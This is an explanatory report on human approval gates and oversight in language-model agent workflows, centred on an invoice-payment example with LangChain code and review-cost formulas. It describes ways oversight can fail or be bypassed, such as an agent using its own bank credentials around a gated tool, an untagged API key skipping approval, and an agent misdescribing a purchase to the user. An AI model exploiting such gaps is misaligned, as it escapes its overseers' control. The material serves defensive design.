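# Human feedback and supervision in workflows run by language models: how they are built, whether they catch errors, and who is responsible

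## Where people fit in a workflow run by a language model

Human supervision of a language-model workflow means that people approve, correct or stop the model's work. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write replies to text. Firms first used these models to draft and summarise. Many now also connect them to payment systems, code repositories and customer records, where a model's output can move money or delete a file, so someone has to decide how much the model may do without human review.

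A workflow is a series of steps, some done by a language model and some by ordinary software, that completes a task. For example, a manufacturer's accounts department might use one to pay the several hundred supplier invoices it receives each month. A language model reads each invoice and extracts the amount, because every supplier lays out its invoices differently. Ordinary software can do most of the matching between the invoice and the firm's earlier purchase order, and it makes the bank transfer. One pass through the workflow, from invoice to payment, is a run.

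An agent is a language model that chooses its own next steps and acts through tools. Suppose an invoice arrives for $4,800 against an order for $4,300. In a fixed workflow, a programmer has decided in advance what happens next, such as sending the invoice to a clerk. An agent might search the mailbox, find a message about a surcharge and pay the invoice, though nobody had specified those steps. *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses "workflow" only for the fixed kind. The word is commonly used more broadly, and a workflow in that sense can include an agent.

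The model produces only text, so to pay a supplier it writes a request, known as a tool call, in a set format. The call names a tool (say, "pay supplier") and gives the supplier, the amount and the account. Other software then reads the call and carries it out. A person can most easily step in before that software acts. LangChain, a software framework for building agents, includes a component that compares each tool call with a policy and, where the policy requires it, holds the call until someone decides what to do with it.

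### Where a person can act

People can first intervene before any invoice arrives, by setting limits on what the system can do. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes an agent's action-space, the actions open to it, from its autonomy, how far it decides for itself when and how to act. The manufacturer can narrow the action-space by letting the agent read suppliers' bank details but not change them, and can reduce its autonomy by giving it a detailed procedure for invoices that don't match. Some products let users set limits for each action. According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, Claude users can mark an action as always allowed, needing approval, or blocked. Limits apply even when nobody is watching, but whoever sets them has to guess what will go wrong. A cap of $5,000 per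 payment would stop an invoice misread as $48,000 but let through a doubtful one for $4,800.

A person can also approve a plan. At the end of the month, the agent might propose to check 200 invoices, pay each one that comes within 15% of its order, and hold the rest. A clerk can change 15% to 2% once, instead of catching each wrong payment separately. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that shows its plan as a list of plain-language steps, lets the user edit them, and starts only when the user accepts. Anthropic added a similar mode to Claude Code, its programming agent, because users faced with dozens of separate requests sometimes stopped paying attention to them.

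Some evidence suggests that checking early helps. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced each of 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems back to the first error that led to the failure. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before it showed in the result was 67% of the run. Plan approval would still have missed many of these errors, since 34 arose while the system was carrying actions out, compared with 37 while it was settling the task or choosing a plan or action. Claude annotated the runs, and most were attempts at benchmark questions, so the proportions are only a rough guide to work on invoices.

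An approval gate is meant to catch errors of execution. It stops the workflow until a person approves, edits or rejects a proposed action. Here the clerk sees a single payment of $4,800 to one supplier and decides on it before the money is sent.

Even when a workflow has no approval gate, a person can watch it and interrupt. For example, a clerk watching the list of payments might notice three in a row to the same supplier and press stop. In Magentic-UI, the user can pause the agent at any moment, take over its web browser, and hand it back.

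A person can also check the output, either by comparing the day's payments with the orders or by following the agent's steps back from the result. The steps are worth checking because Wang and colleagues found that in 72% of their failed runs, the record contained something that contradicted the error before the failure occurred, and in 88% of those cases no agent had acted on it. How useful an output check is depends on the output, since a clerk can read a draft report before it is sent, but a completed payment has already gone out.

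Finally, a person can correct errors afterwards, for example by asking the supplier for the money back and fixing the ledger. Restarting the agent from an earlier point does not make these corrections. Wang and colleagues point out that a restored agent can even repeat a payment it had already made.

### Supervision and feedback

Most of these acts are supervision, which affects the current run, while feedback changes later runs. The two are easy to confuse because one action can be both. When the clerk changes $4,800 to $4,300, the right amount goes out today. Next month's invoice from the same supplier will go better only if somebody uses the correction, for instance by rewriting the model's instructions or adding the case to a set of examples. Otherwise, the clerk will have to make the same correction again. Magentic-UI has a separate function that lets the user save a plan that worked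 and reuse it for similar tasks.

A company that advertises a "human in the loop" could mean several different things. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the phrase to several older fields. In aviation the person was there to prevent harm, in autonomous weapons to authorise an action, and in machine learning to supply judgements for further training.

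In the narrower sense that matters for supervision, a person is in the loop when a step waits for that person's decision. A person is on the loop when the system proceeds while he or she watches and can intervene. IMDA describes four degrees of involvement that run from one to the other:

- The person directs and approves every step.
- The agent needs approval at significant steps, such as any payment, and the person can take over at any time.
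- The agent needs approval only at critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount.
- The agent needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions later.

The first three arrangements put a person in the loop. The fourth puts a person on the loop only if someone watches the payments as they go out. An audit a month later puts a person neither in the loop nor on it. The terms also describe steps better than whole systems, since the same clerk can be in the loop for payments above $5,000 and on the loop for the rest.

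As people gain experience, they seem to shift from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reports on the use of Claude Code, users with fewer than 50 sessions had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the share was above 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent between starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets these increases as a shift to monitoring. That is plausible, but the figures don't measure how many errors people caught, and 17% of the interruptions in a large sample happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

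The finding is also about programming, where people can test and compare the output before they release it. An instant bank transfer leaves no time for such checks. A clerk on the loop can stop the next payment, but can stop the current one only if there is a delay between the decision to pay and the transfer.

An agent can also involve a person by stopping to ask a question. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that it may not have stopped at the right moments.

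### The four parties

One party often builds these places for a person and another fills them. The platform provider, such as Anthropic or the LangChain project, supplies the model service, agent framework or agent product on which others build. The application developer, here perhaps a software company that sells invoice processing, builds a particular workflow on top. The deploying organisation, here the manufacturer, puts the workflow to use and appoints the people who check it. The reviewer, here the clerk, judges a proposed payment or a finished batch.

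These are roles, and one firm or person may fill several. If the manufacturer's own programmers write the workflow, the manufacturer is both the developer and the deploying organisation. Anthropic is a platform provider when it sells access to its models and an application developer when it builds Claude Code, which its own staff also use. A self-employed consultant who has an agent file her travel receipts is both the deploying organisation and the only reviewer. In other cases, a firm deploys an agent that somebody else built. This is common enough that Singapore's regulator addressed it when it revised its framework in May 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) lists third-party agents among the subjects of the new case studies.

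Mitchell and colleagues see a particular difficulty when the user is also the reviewer. The user wants the task done but must also grant permissions, judge whether each step is safe and foresee its possible consequences. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers, deployers and users should share oversight, but that nearly all of it now falls to users. How the parties divide these duties in practice and how the law divides them are separate questions.

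### Detection, false rejection and the approval rate

Two numbers describe how well any reviewer performs. The detection rate is the share of wrong or harmful items that the reviewer catches. The false rejection rate is the share of acceptable actions that the reviewer blocks. In an invented example, two clerks each review the same 1,000 proposed payments, of which 20 are wrong.

| | Clerk A | Clerk B |
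|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments rejected | 18 | 2 |
| Wrong payments approved | 2 | 18 |
| Correct payments rejected | 12 | 28 |
| Correct payments approved | 968 | 952 |
| **Approval rate** | **97%** | **97%** |
| **Detection rate** | **90%** | **10%** |
| **False rejection rate** | **1.2%** | **2.9%** |

Both clerks approve 970 payments. A manager who sees only the approval rate cannot tell them apart, although one lets through nine times as many wrong payments as the other. Write *p* for the share of payments that are wrong, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false rejection rate. Then

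approval rate = 1 − *pd* − (1 − *p*)*f*

which is one equation with three unknowns. Taken alone, 97% would even fit a clerk who approved 970 wrong payments and blocked the only 30 correct ones. Knowing that *p* is 2% helps with false rejections, which can then be at most 30 in 980. It does nothing for detection, which could still lie anywhere from zero to 100%. Rare errors make this worse. With *p* at 2% and *f* fixed, the distance between catching every wrong payment and catching none is two percentage points of approval rate, and a clerk who approves everything unread will be right 98% of the time. To learn *d*, someone has to find out independently which payments were wrong, or plant some wrong ones and count.

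### How common human checking is

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed survey of working systems. It draws on 306 questionnaires from people building agents and on interviews with 20 development teams between April and November 2025. Its main results cover the 86 questionnaires that described a system in production or in a pilot. Five of the interviewed teams built for users inside their own organisation, and 15 built for outside enterprise customers.

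In 68% of the deployed systems, the agent could take at most ten steps before it needed input from a user, and in 47% it could take at most four. To gain confidence in the quality of the output, 74% used what the survey called human-in-the-loop methods, while 52% used another model as a judge or a similar model-based check.

Neither figure measures the share of systems in which a person approves actions. The first question was about "user input", which includes ordinary chat replies as well as decisions to approve or reject an action. The second listed expert review, citation checking, crowdsourced ratings and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) as forms of human involvement, and a team can do several of these before launch and never again. Respondents could also select any number of methods, so the 74% doesn't support the abstract's statement that these teams "depend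 primarily on human evaluation".

The samples are also small. All questions were optional, and 60 people answered the first and 31 the second. Even if those 31 were a random sample, the true share could lie between about 57% and 86%. The sample was not random, because the researchers recruited through professional networks and events. Pan and colleagues advise reading the results as qualitative evidence rather than fixed estimates of prevalence.

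The interviews give more detail about how people check agents' work. One team's agent recommends repairs to a computer system, and engineers carry them out. Six teams set a limit beforehand by letting their agents read data but not change anything. Teams whose agents deal with outside customers said a person must approve critical steps. Teams rely on people partly because few tasks quickly show whether the agent succeeded. Code either passes its tests or fails them, but a mistake by an agent handling insurance may surface only as a financial loss or a delayed approval for a patient.

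Anthropic instead studied individual tool calls, sampling 998,481 of them from customers' traffic in late 2025 and early 2026. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. This is close to the 74% only by coincidence, because it counts tool calls rather than systems. Claude classified the calls and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats such figures as upper bounds. Involvement fell from 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic's partial explanation is that approving each step becomes less practical as a task has more steps.

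## How a workflow pauses for a human decision

An approval gate has to hold back one action while keeping everything the workflow has already done. It then has to continue when somebody answers, perhaps two days later and on another machine. Take the agent that found a message about a surcharge and now proposes to pay $4,800 against an order for $4,300. The LangChain component that holds tool calls is middleware, software that sits between the model and its tools. Going by LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, it would handle the payment in six steps:

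1. The model proposes the payment by writing a tool call with the invoice number, the account and the amount.
2. The middleware compares the call with a policy, which is a list of tools. Beside each tool, the developer has written whether calls to it run freely or wait. Calls to a tool missing from the list run freely.
3. If the call has to wait, the middleware raises an interrupt, which stops execution.
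4. The framework stores the saved state, including the conversation so far and the pending call, under an identifier called a thread ID.
5. The application notifies the clerk and collects a decision. The framework supplies the tool's name and arguments, but the developer has to write the part that sends an email or fills a queue.
6. The application calls the agent again with the decision and the same thread ID. The framework loads the saved state, acts on the decision and gives the model a result, and the run resumes.

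The simplest place to keep the saved state is the program's own memory. This is fine for testing, but a restart would erase the state along with the waiting payment. LangChain recommends a database for real use.

OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, the Agents SDK, follows much the same order. The developer marks a tool as needing approval, according to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*. When the model calls that tool, the run returns a list of pending calls and a state object from which it can resume. If the human decision may take a while, the application has to store that object. An example in OpenAI's Python guide writes it to disk and loads it later.

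Some settings with similar names don't pause the workflow before the agent acts. Rao (2026) compared six toolkits in *How Agent Frameworks Solve Human-in-the-Loop* and found that CrewAI's "human input" setting pauses only after the agent has finished its task. By then, tool calls such as a payment to a supplier have already run.

### The four responses

The clerk can answer a LangChain request in four ways, and the model receives something different after each.

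| Response | What runs | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The payment as proposed | The payment tool's ordinary result |
| Edit | The payment with the clerk's changes | A note that a reviewer replaced the call, then the tool's result |
| Reject | Nothing | An error message with the clerk's reason |
| Respond | Nothing | The clerk's text, marked as a successful result |

The workflow adds the note after an edit because the conversation still contains the model's original call for $4,800. Without an explanation, the model might treat a payment of $4,300 as a mistake and send the other $500. The standard note gives the arguments the tool ran with and adds, "Do not re-issue your original call." Developers can remove the note, though that seems unwise for payments. Even with the note, LangChain advises small edits, because a large change can lead the model to rethink its approach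 and run the tool again.

A rejection needs a reason, since "no" could mean that the invoice is fraudulent, that someone should ask the supplier about it, or that the right amount is $4,300. If the clerk gives no reason, the middleware, in its standard mode, sends the model a default message not to retry the same call unless the user asks. The model can still propose a different payment, which would also have to pass the gate.

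"Respond" is meant for tools that exist only to ask a person something. If the clerk uses it on a payment and types "duplicate, do not pay", no money moves, but the model receives those words as the output of a successful payment and may record the invoice as paid. The developer can prevent this by leaving "respond" off the list of answers that the payment tool accepts. LangChain's JavaScript version also marks messages that come from a rejection or a response, so the application's interface can distinguish them from real tool output.

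OpenAI's toolkit offers only approval and rejection, according to Rao. A clerk who wants to change a payment to $4,300 has to reject the call, give the correct amount as the reason, and wait for the model to propose a new call. This is slower than editing the call in LangChain, where the edited call runs immediately, but it lets the clerk see the corrected payment before it goes out. LangChain checks that the new amount is a number, so it would stop "43OO" typed with the letter O instead of zeros, but it would let a mistaken $43,000 through.

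### The invoice payment in code

In the sketch below, `ledger`, `bank` and `queue` stand for the manufacturer's own systems. The other names come from LangChain.

```python
@tool
def pay_supplier(invoice_id: str, account_id: str, amount_cents: int) -> str:
    """Pay one supplier invoice."""
    invoice = ledger.read(invoice_id)       # read again because days may have passed
    if invoice.paid or invoice.account_id != account_id:
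        return "Not paid. The invoice has changed and needs a new review."
    bank.pay(account_id, amount_cents,
             idempotency_key="invoice-" + invoice_id)  # a retry uses the same key
    ledger.mark_paid(invoice_id)
    return "Paid"

agent = create_agent(
    model=MODEL,
    tools=[read_invoice, pay_supplier],
    middleware=[HumanInTheLoopMiddleware(
        interrupt_on={
            "read_invoice": False,          # runs freely
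            "pay_supplier": {               # always waits; "respond" left out
                "allowed_decisions": ["approve", "edit", "reject"]},
        },
        interrupt_mode="per_call",          # a separate request per payment
    )],
    checkpointer=database_saver,            # saved state survives a restart
)

# Run until the agent finishes or a payment has to wait
config = {"configurable": {"thread_id": "invoice-2041"}}
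paused = agent.invoke(task, config=config, version="v2")
for request in paused.interrupts:
    queue.add(request.id, request.value["args"], expires="3 days")

# Later, in the code that handles the clerk's answer
agent.invoke(Command(resume={request_id: {"type": "approve"}}),
             config=config, version="v2")
```

Even when the approval gate works as designed, the workflow can pay the wrong amount or pay twice. The tool therefore reads the ledger again to check the amount and attaches a key to the payment to prevent a duplicate.

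### The states of a request

A request for approval passes through these states:

```
proposed --- no approval needed ---> executed
proposed --- approval needed ------> waiting

waiting --- clerk accepts ---------> approved ---> executed (or failed)
waiting --- clerk changes it ------> edited -----> executed (or failed)
waiting --- clerk refuses ---------> rejected      (end of the request)
waiting --- deadline passes -------> expired       (end of the request)
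```

A workflow needs to record "approved" and "executed" as separate states, because a bank can refuse a payment that a clerk has approved, and a firm that treated approval as proof of payment would miss the failure. Stripe, a payments company, lets its business customers require a second person's approval for sensitive actions. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* lists one event for the reviewer's approval and two others for the action's later success or failure.

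The clerk might also click "approve" on an old email after the request has closed. *How Code Mode works*, from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes the company's product, in which the model writes a short program that calls tools. Code Mode can resume only a paused run, so a late approval cannot restart a run that has finished or been rejected. Rejection ends the whole run in Code Mode, while in LangChain the model carries on and can try something else.

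A clerk who edits a payment request has in effect written a new payment, and in the LangChain design it goes out without anyone else checking it. Stripe does not let people approve their own requests. A firm that wants two people to agree on large payments could apply the same principle by sending an edited request back to "waiting" for a second reviewer.

### Paying twice

When a workflow resumes, LangGraph, the library underneath LangChain's agents, restarts the interrupted step from the beginning, not from the line where it stopped. If a single step pays a $60 delivery charge and then asks for approval of the $4,800, the step starts over when the clerk answers, and the supplier gets a second $60. LangChain recommends placing such actions after the pause or in a step of their own. The ready-made middleware runs the gated tool only after the answer, but middleware listed ahead of it can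 run again.

A payment can also go out twice even when the gate works correctly. The bank might complete the transfer but lose the connection before it replies, so the workflow records a failure and tries again. Cloudflare's *Rules of Workflows* gives the example of a monthly subscription and advises checking before each attempt whether the customer has already paid. This helps, but if two attempts run close together, both checks could show the invoice as unpaid.

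An idempotency key covers that gap. It is a label the sender attaches to a request so that the receiving system can recognise a repeat. If a second request arrives with the same key, the older version of Stripe's interface returns the result of the first instead of paying again, according to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*. If the amount or another parameter has changed, the interface returns an error. The key has to come from something stable, such as the invoice number. A random key created inside a step that restarts would be new each time, so the receiving system would not recognise the repeat.

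In that older version, Stripe may also remove keys once they are 24 hours old, and a retry after removal counts as a new payment. The sketch therefore checks the ledger as well, so that a payment recorded on Friday is not repeated by a retry on Monday. The key is still needed to prevent a duplicate when the retry comes within seconds, before the ledger has an entry.

Code Mode handles restarts by logging finished calls and their results. After an approval, it runs the model's program again from the start but supplies the recorded results instead of repeating the calls. This works only if the program makes the same calls in the same order with the same arguments. A program that put the current time into a payment reference would produce a different reference on the second run, and Cloudflare's software would end the run with an error. The developer can avoid this by having the software record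 the time once and reuse it.

### Requests nobody answers

A paused LangChain run waits indefinitely. This causes no technical error, but the supplier goes unpaid, so the application needs a deadline and a plan for what happens before it. An expense-claim example in Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* schedules a reminder after four hours and an escalation to a manager after 24 hours, and stops waiting after seven days. The escalation has to come well before the deadline, because when the seven days run out, the example code reports that it is escalating to a manager but then ends the run with an error, so the manager has nothing to approve.

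The deadline should also survive a crash. Temporal's software, which keeps long-running workflows going through failures, stores the timer with the workflow. The sample in Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* waits five minutes by default and then cancels the action. In the invoice sketch, the queue would have to store the three-day deadline and send a rejection when it passes.

A payment should not go ahead if nobody answers the approval request. OpenAI gives the same advice for sensitive cybersecurity actions when the review times out or the reviewer is unavailable. Rao notes that another toolkit, Agno, lets developers choose automatic approval on timeout. With that setting, an unanswered request only delays the action. This might be acceptable for a draft on an internal website, but a fraudulent invoice would be paid if the clerk who should review it were on holiday.

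Requests can also go unanswered because nobody knows about them. Stripe lets a firm assign reviews either to named people or to everyone with a certain role, but emails only the named people. If the manufacturer assigns its payment reviews to "Administrators", a request could expire after 14 days because none of them opened the page it was on.

### Several requests at once

By default, LangChain collects all the calls from one model turn that need review into a single request, and the application must return the decisions in the same order. If the clerk's screen sorts payments by amount and the application returns the decisions in that order, the approval meant for a $300 payment can release the one for $4,800.

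The remedy is to give every request an identifier and use it to match each answer to its request. LangChain's newer per-call mode does this, and LangChain recommends it for new agents and plans to make it the default. Temporal's sample accepts a decision only if its identifier matches the pending request's.

In per-call mode, if the application sends several answers together and one is invalid, the tools for the others can run while their requests still appear to be waiting. A clerk who answers those requests again will run the tools a second time. LangChain advises checking every answer before sending them together, or sending them one at a time.

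### Changes during the wait

Suppose the agent proposes a payment on Monday, a colleague pays the invoice by hand on Tuesday, and the clerk approves the request on Wednesday. The supplier gets paid twice, even though the approval is genuine and the arguments are the ones the clerk saw. LangChain recommends reading outside data again after a long pause, just before the action. The workflow should also check permission again if someone may have withdrawn it in the meantime. If the facts have changed, the tool should refuse to pay and ask for a new review.

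A late approval can also take effect sooner than the reviewer expects. *Payment Order Statuses*, by Modern Treasury, which sells payment software to businesses, says that an order approved after its intended date goes to the bank at the earliest opportunity.

A policy change during the wait can override the clerk's decision. LangChain lets developers add a rule that uses a call's arguments to determine whether it needs approval, for example "only payments above $4,500". The rule runs once before the pause and again on resume. If it no longer requires approval the second time, the tool runs and the framework ignores the clerk's answer, even a rejection. So if the clerk rejects the $4,800 payment but a developer has meanwhile raised the limit to $5,000, the payment still goes through.

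LangChain therefore requires the rule to return the same result for the same call, so the rule should not depend on anything that can change during the wait, such as the day's total spending or whether a supplier is new. Developers should also clear the waiting requests before changing a limit. The sketch avoids the problem by sending every payment to the clerk, which leaves aside the question of which payments need review.

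### Tying approval to the exact payment

An approval should cover one payment to one account for one amount. Some toolkits make it easy to approve much more. OpenAI's JavaScript toolkit, for example, has an option that approves a tool for the rest of the run. The option is convenient when an agent reads files, but a clerk who chose it for a $300 payment would also have approved payment of a later invoice misread as $48,000.

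The same gap can occur by accident if an application passes the clerk's "yes" back to the model and has it write the tool call again, because the second call may differ from the first. The application should execute the stored call that the clerk saw, as LangChain does after an approval.

EU payment law has a stricter version of this idea, called dynamic linking. Under the chapter *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*, a person who authorises a payment must see the amount and the payee, and the authentication code must be specific to both. Changing either invalidates the code. For a batch of payments, the code covers the total and the specified payees. These rules cover how payers authenticate themselves to a bank or other payment provider, rather than how a firm approves its agent's work, but the manufacturer could copy the method. Its queue could store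 a fingerprint of the invoice number, account and amount with each approval, and the payment tool could reject any call that didn't match.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* applies a similar method to purchases by agents. The merchant signs the purchase details, and the user's approval includes a hash, a short code calculated from those details that changes if any of them does. Before completing the sale, the merchant recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the approval. The protocol also requires the approval screen to run on ordinary software, without a language model, because an agent that had picked the wrong item could also misdescribe it to the user.

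Another approach is to lock the payment once it is approved. Modern Treasury's *Update Payment Order* allows changes to the amount or the receiving account only while an order still needs approval. The company recommends cancelling an approved order and creating a new one. An attempt to change a locked field still returns a success code, along with the original data, so a program that checked only the code would wrongly report that the change had been made.

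### Where to put the gate

These gates sit in different layers of software. The model, at the top, proposes the payment. Below it, the agent framework runs the model's tool calls, a durable workflow service may keep the steps going over days or months, and the payment system moves the money.

| Location of the gate | What it still guarantees when the layers above fail | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
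| Agent framework | A wrong or manipulated call from the model waits for a person | A second route to the bank that the policy does not cover |
| Durable workflow service | The request and its deadline survive if the agent's process crashes | Other code that can pay without going through the workflow |
| Payment system | The payment waits even if the model, framework and workflow are all faulty | Credentials to which the approval rule does not apply |

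A gate in the agent framework is the easiest to add, and the framework can show the clerk the whole conversation. But the gate controls only the calls that pass through it. If the agent can also run commands on a computer where the bank password is stored, it can pay without calling the gated tool. OpenAI recommends putting checks next to the tool that has the outside effect, partly because its automatic checks on an agent's input run only for the first agent in a chain.

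A durable workflow service is better at waiting. Cloudflare documents three patterns, which differ mainly in who introduces the pause and how long it can last:

- In a workflow approval, the application developer adds the gate, and the request can wait for months or years without keeping an agent running.
- In Code Mode, the developer marks particular tools as needing approval, and the model's program stops when it reaches one. The request lasts until an expiry time that the developer sets.
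- In the third pattern, the developer of an outside tool server decides that a call needs more information or a step such as a payment authorisation, and the agent passes the question to the user. This usually takes minutes. It relies on the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools.

The first two would suit the invoice, since the clerk may be away for a week, but neither stops an agent that has its own access to the bank.

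A payment system can hold an agent's payment until a person approves it. Software logs in to Stripe with a secret code called an API key, and a firm can tag a key as belonging to an agent. If an agent with such a key tries to pay a supplier, Stripe by default returns an error and creates a request for a reviewer. If the reviewer approves, Stripe completes the payment itself, so the agent can't change it between approval and payment.

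Stripe can require approval for outbound payments only when they come from keys tagged as an agent's, so a developer who gives the agent an ordinary key removes the approval step from supplier payments. An administrator can also delete an approval rule, although the firm can require approval for that too.

The payment system also has the least context. It records the $4,800 amount and the account the money will go to, but not the $4,300 order or the message about the surcharge, unless the application attaches an explanation. Someone reviewing the payment at this stage can stop it if the account is unknown, but may have no reason to question a familiar supplier's invoice that is $500 too high.

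A workflow can also withhold the means of payment until someone approves. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes a consumer wallet in which the person approves each purchase before the agent receives a single-use card or token. The wallet can restrict the card or token by amount, currency and merchant, which leaves little for an agent to misuse if it goes wrong after the approval.

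The manufacturer could combine a gate in the payment system with a pause in the workflow, but the two have to be coordinated. An agent that mistakes Stripe's error for an ordinary failure might try again and create a second request for the same invoice. For approvals held in an outside system, LangChain recommends submitting the job once, saving its identifier, and pausing in a separate step. When the run resumes, the workflow checks the job's status and pauses again if the decision is still pending. The clerk's return to the workflow then only triggers this check, and the payment system still controls whether the money is released.

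## Choosing which steps a person should review

The invoice sketch sends every payment to the clerk. That may be manageable for a few hundred payments a month, but an agent that also reads the mailbox, updates the ledger and writes to suppliers could make thousands of tool calls, most of them harmless. Somebody has to decide which calls should wait for a person to review them.

### Fixed rules

The simplest way to choose is with a rule in ordinary code. *Tool Approvals*, part of the documentation for the agent-building toolkit AI SDK, gives an example that refuses any payment started by a non-administrator. An administrator's payment waits for approval if it is above 1,000 and otherwise runs at once. As in LangChain, a tool without a rule runs without approval, so developers have to remember to add a rule for each new tool.

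Besides the tool and the amount, a rule can also depend on whether the action can be undone. The manufacturer might let its agent read any invoice but require approval for any change to a supplier's bank details, since one bad change would misdirect every later payment. Only 0.8% of the nearly one million tool calls that Anthropic sampled appeared irreversible, so a rule that held just those would produce about eight approval requests per thousand calls. But almost half the calls came from software engineering, where people can usually restore an earlier version of a file. The share would be much higher for an agent that makes instant bank transfers.

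*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) combines three tests into one rule. The agent hands over to a person if its chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a spending limit.

Fixed rules are predictable, and an auditor can read them. But a $1,000 limit treats a correct $4,800 payment the same as a wrong one, and the rule doesn't include a reason for setting the limit at $1,000 rather than $100.

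### What a review is worth

A review costs the clerk's time whether or not the payment is wrong. It saves money only if the payment is wrong and the clerk notices. So review pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *K*

Here *p* is the chance that the action is wrong, *d* is the detection rate, *L* is the loss from a wrong action, and *c* is the cost of the review. The last term is the expected cost of false rejections, where *f* is the false rejection rate and *K* is the cost of one false rejection, such as late fees or calls to the supplier.

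Suppose 2% of payments are wrong, each wrong payment loses $500 (for example, the agent pays $4,800 on a $4,300 order), and each review costs $1 of the clerk's time. Ignoring false rejections, review breaks even if the clerk catches 10% of wrong payments, because 0.02 × 0.10 × $500 is $1. If the clerk catches 60%, each $1 review prevents $6 in losses on average.

The two clerks from the earlier example both approved 97% of payments, but their reviews differ greatly in value. Clerk A catches 90% of wrong payments, so each review prevents $9 of expected loss. Clerk B catches 10%, so each review prevents $1, which only just covers the cost of the clerk's time. If each false rejection costs $20, Clerk B's 28 false rejections per 1,000 payments add $0.56 to the cost per payment, and the manufacturer would be better off with no review than with Clerk B's.

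The same calculation can set the limit for a fixed rule. At a detection rate of 60%, review is worth its cost when the possible loss is more than about $83. That loss, *L*, can be smaller than the payment because it counts only what the firm cannot get back. If suppliers returned four of every five overpaid dollars, *L* would fall from $500 to $100, and the clerk would have to catch half the wrong payments for review to break even. For a payment to a fraudster's account, *L* might be the whole amount.

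*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a simpler version that assumes the person is always right. The agent should then hand over whenever its chance of being correct is below 1 − *c*/*L*, or 99.8% with the figures above. A clerk who catches 60% of errors lowers this threshold only slightly, to about 99.7%, because review costs so little compared with the loss.

The reviewer's accuracy matters more if the reviewer redoes the work instead of checking it. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) analyses this case for a small model that can pass a task to a stronger one. If the small model has no further work to do, it should hand over the task when its chance of being right is below *q* − *c*/*L*, where *q* is the stronger model's chance of being right. For a clerk who re-enters invoices from scratch and gets 97% of them right, the threshold would be 96.8%. An agent that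 is justifiably 98% sure should keep the invoice.

### When requests multiply

So far *d* has been a fixed number, but it may fall as requests multiply. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, puts this into a formula. The detection rate for the *n*th review is

*d*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

where *C* is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points with each further review. By the 50th the detection rate is 50%, and from the 65th onwards it stays at 20%.

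This is a model in which Turan chose the shape of the curve and its numbers, and no real reviewers took part. The formula assumes that reviewers start out perfect, though Turan notes that real ones make mistakes even when fresh. It also doesn't account for recovery after a break.

Turan applied the model to 125 possible actions by a coding agent, most of them deliberately hard to judge. With a capacity of 25, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when every action was sent to the reviewer. Under the best policy, 64% of the actions went to the reviewer and 42% of the dangerous ones got through. With a capacity of 50, the best share to send rose to 72%. These percentages depend on an unusually hard set of actions and on one person's labels for them, so they should not be used to decide how much a firm should review.

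The reason for the effect is easier to see with invoices. Suppose 100 payments arrive, of which 25 go to new suppliers and have a 5% chance of being wrong. The other 75 have a 1% chance, so the average is again 2%, and two wrong payments are expected in all. With a capacity of 25 and the same costs as before, Turan's formula gives:

| What the clerk reviews | Wrong payments caught, on average | Loss prevented minus cost of review |
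|---|---|---|
| Only the 25 riskier payments | 1.25 | $600 |
| All 100, in random order | 1.11 | $456 |
| All 100, riskier payments first | 1.56 | $678 |

Reviewing all 100 payments in random order costs four times as much as reviewing only the 25 riskier ones and catches fewer errors. The cost rule, applied to one randomly chosen payment at a time, would still justify all 100 reviews, because even at a detection rate of 20% a $1 review prevents $2 of loss. But the rule doesn't account for how each review lowers the detection rate for later ones. Sorting the queue by risk avoids most of this problem, if the payments can wait long enough to be sorted and the firm can tell which ones are riskier.

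### Deferral by confidence

A new supplier is one sign of risk, and low confidence from the model is another. Deferral means passing a case from the model to a person under a stated rule, for instance whenever the model is less than 95% confident.

Raising the threshold gives people more work and leaves fewer errors. A small model tested in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) got 7.31% of 1,218 questions wrong. Among the 80% of answers it was most confident about, 2.56% were wrong, and among the top 35% none were. The least confident fifth therefore contained 64 of the 89 errors. Someone reviewing that fifth would find an error in about one answer in four, compared with one in 14 overall, so each review would be worth more. (In the study, the deferred questions went to a larger model.)

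A firm can pick out the least confident fifth as long as the model's confidence scores are in the right order. It can apply the cost rule only if the scores are also calibrated, meaning, for example, that 90% of the payments scored at 90% confidence are correct. With a detection rate of 60%, the manufacturer should review any payment with more than about a 0.3% chance of being wrong. If the agent reports 99.9% confidence in payments of which 2% are wrong, none of them will reach the clerk, and the firm will forgo a net saving of $5 per payment.

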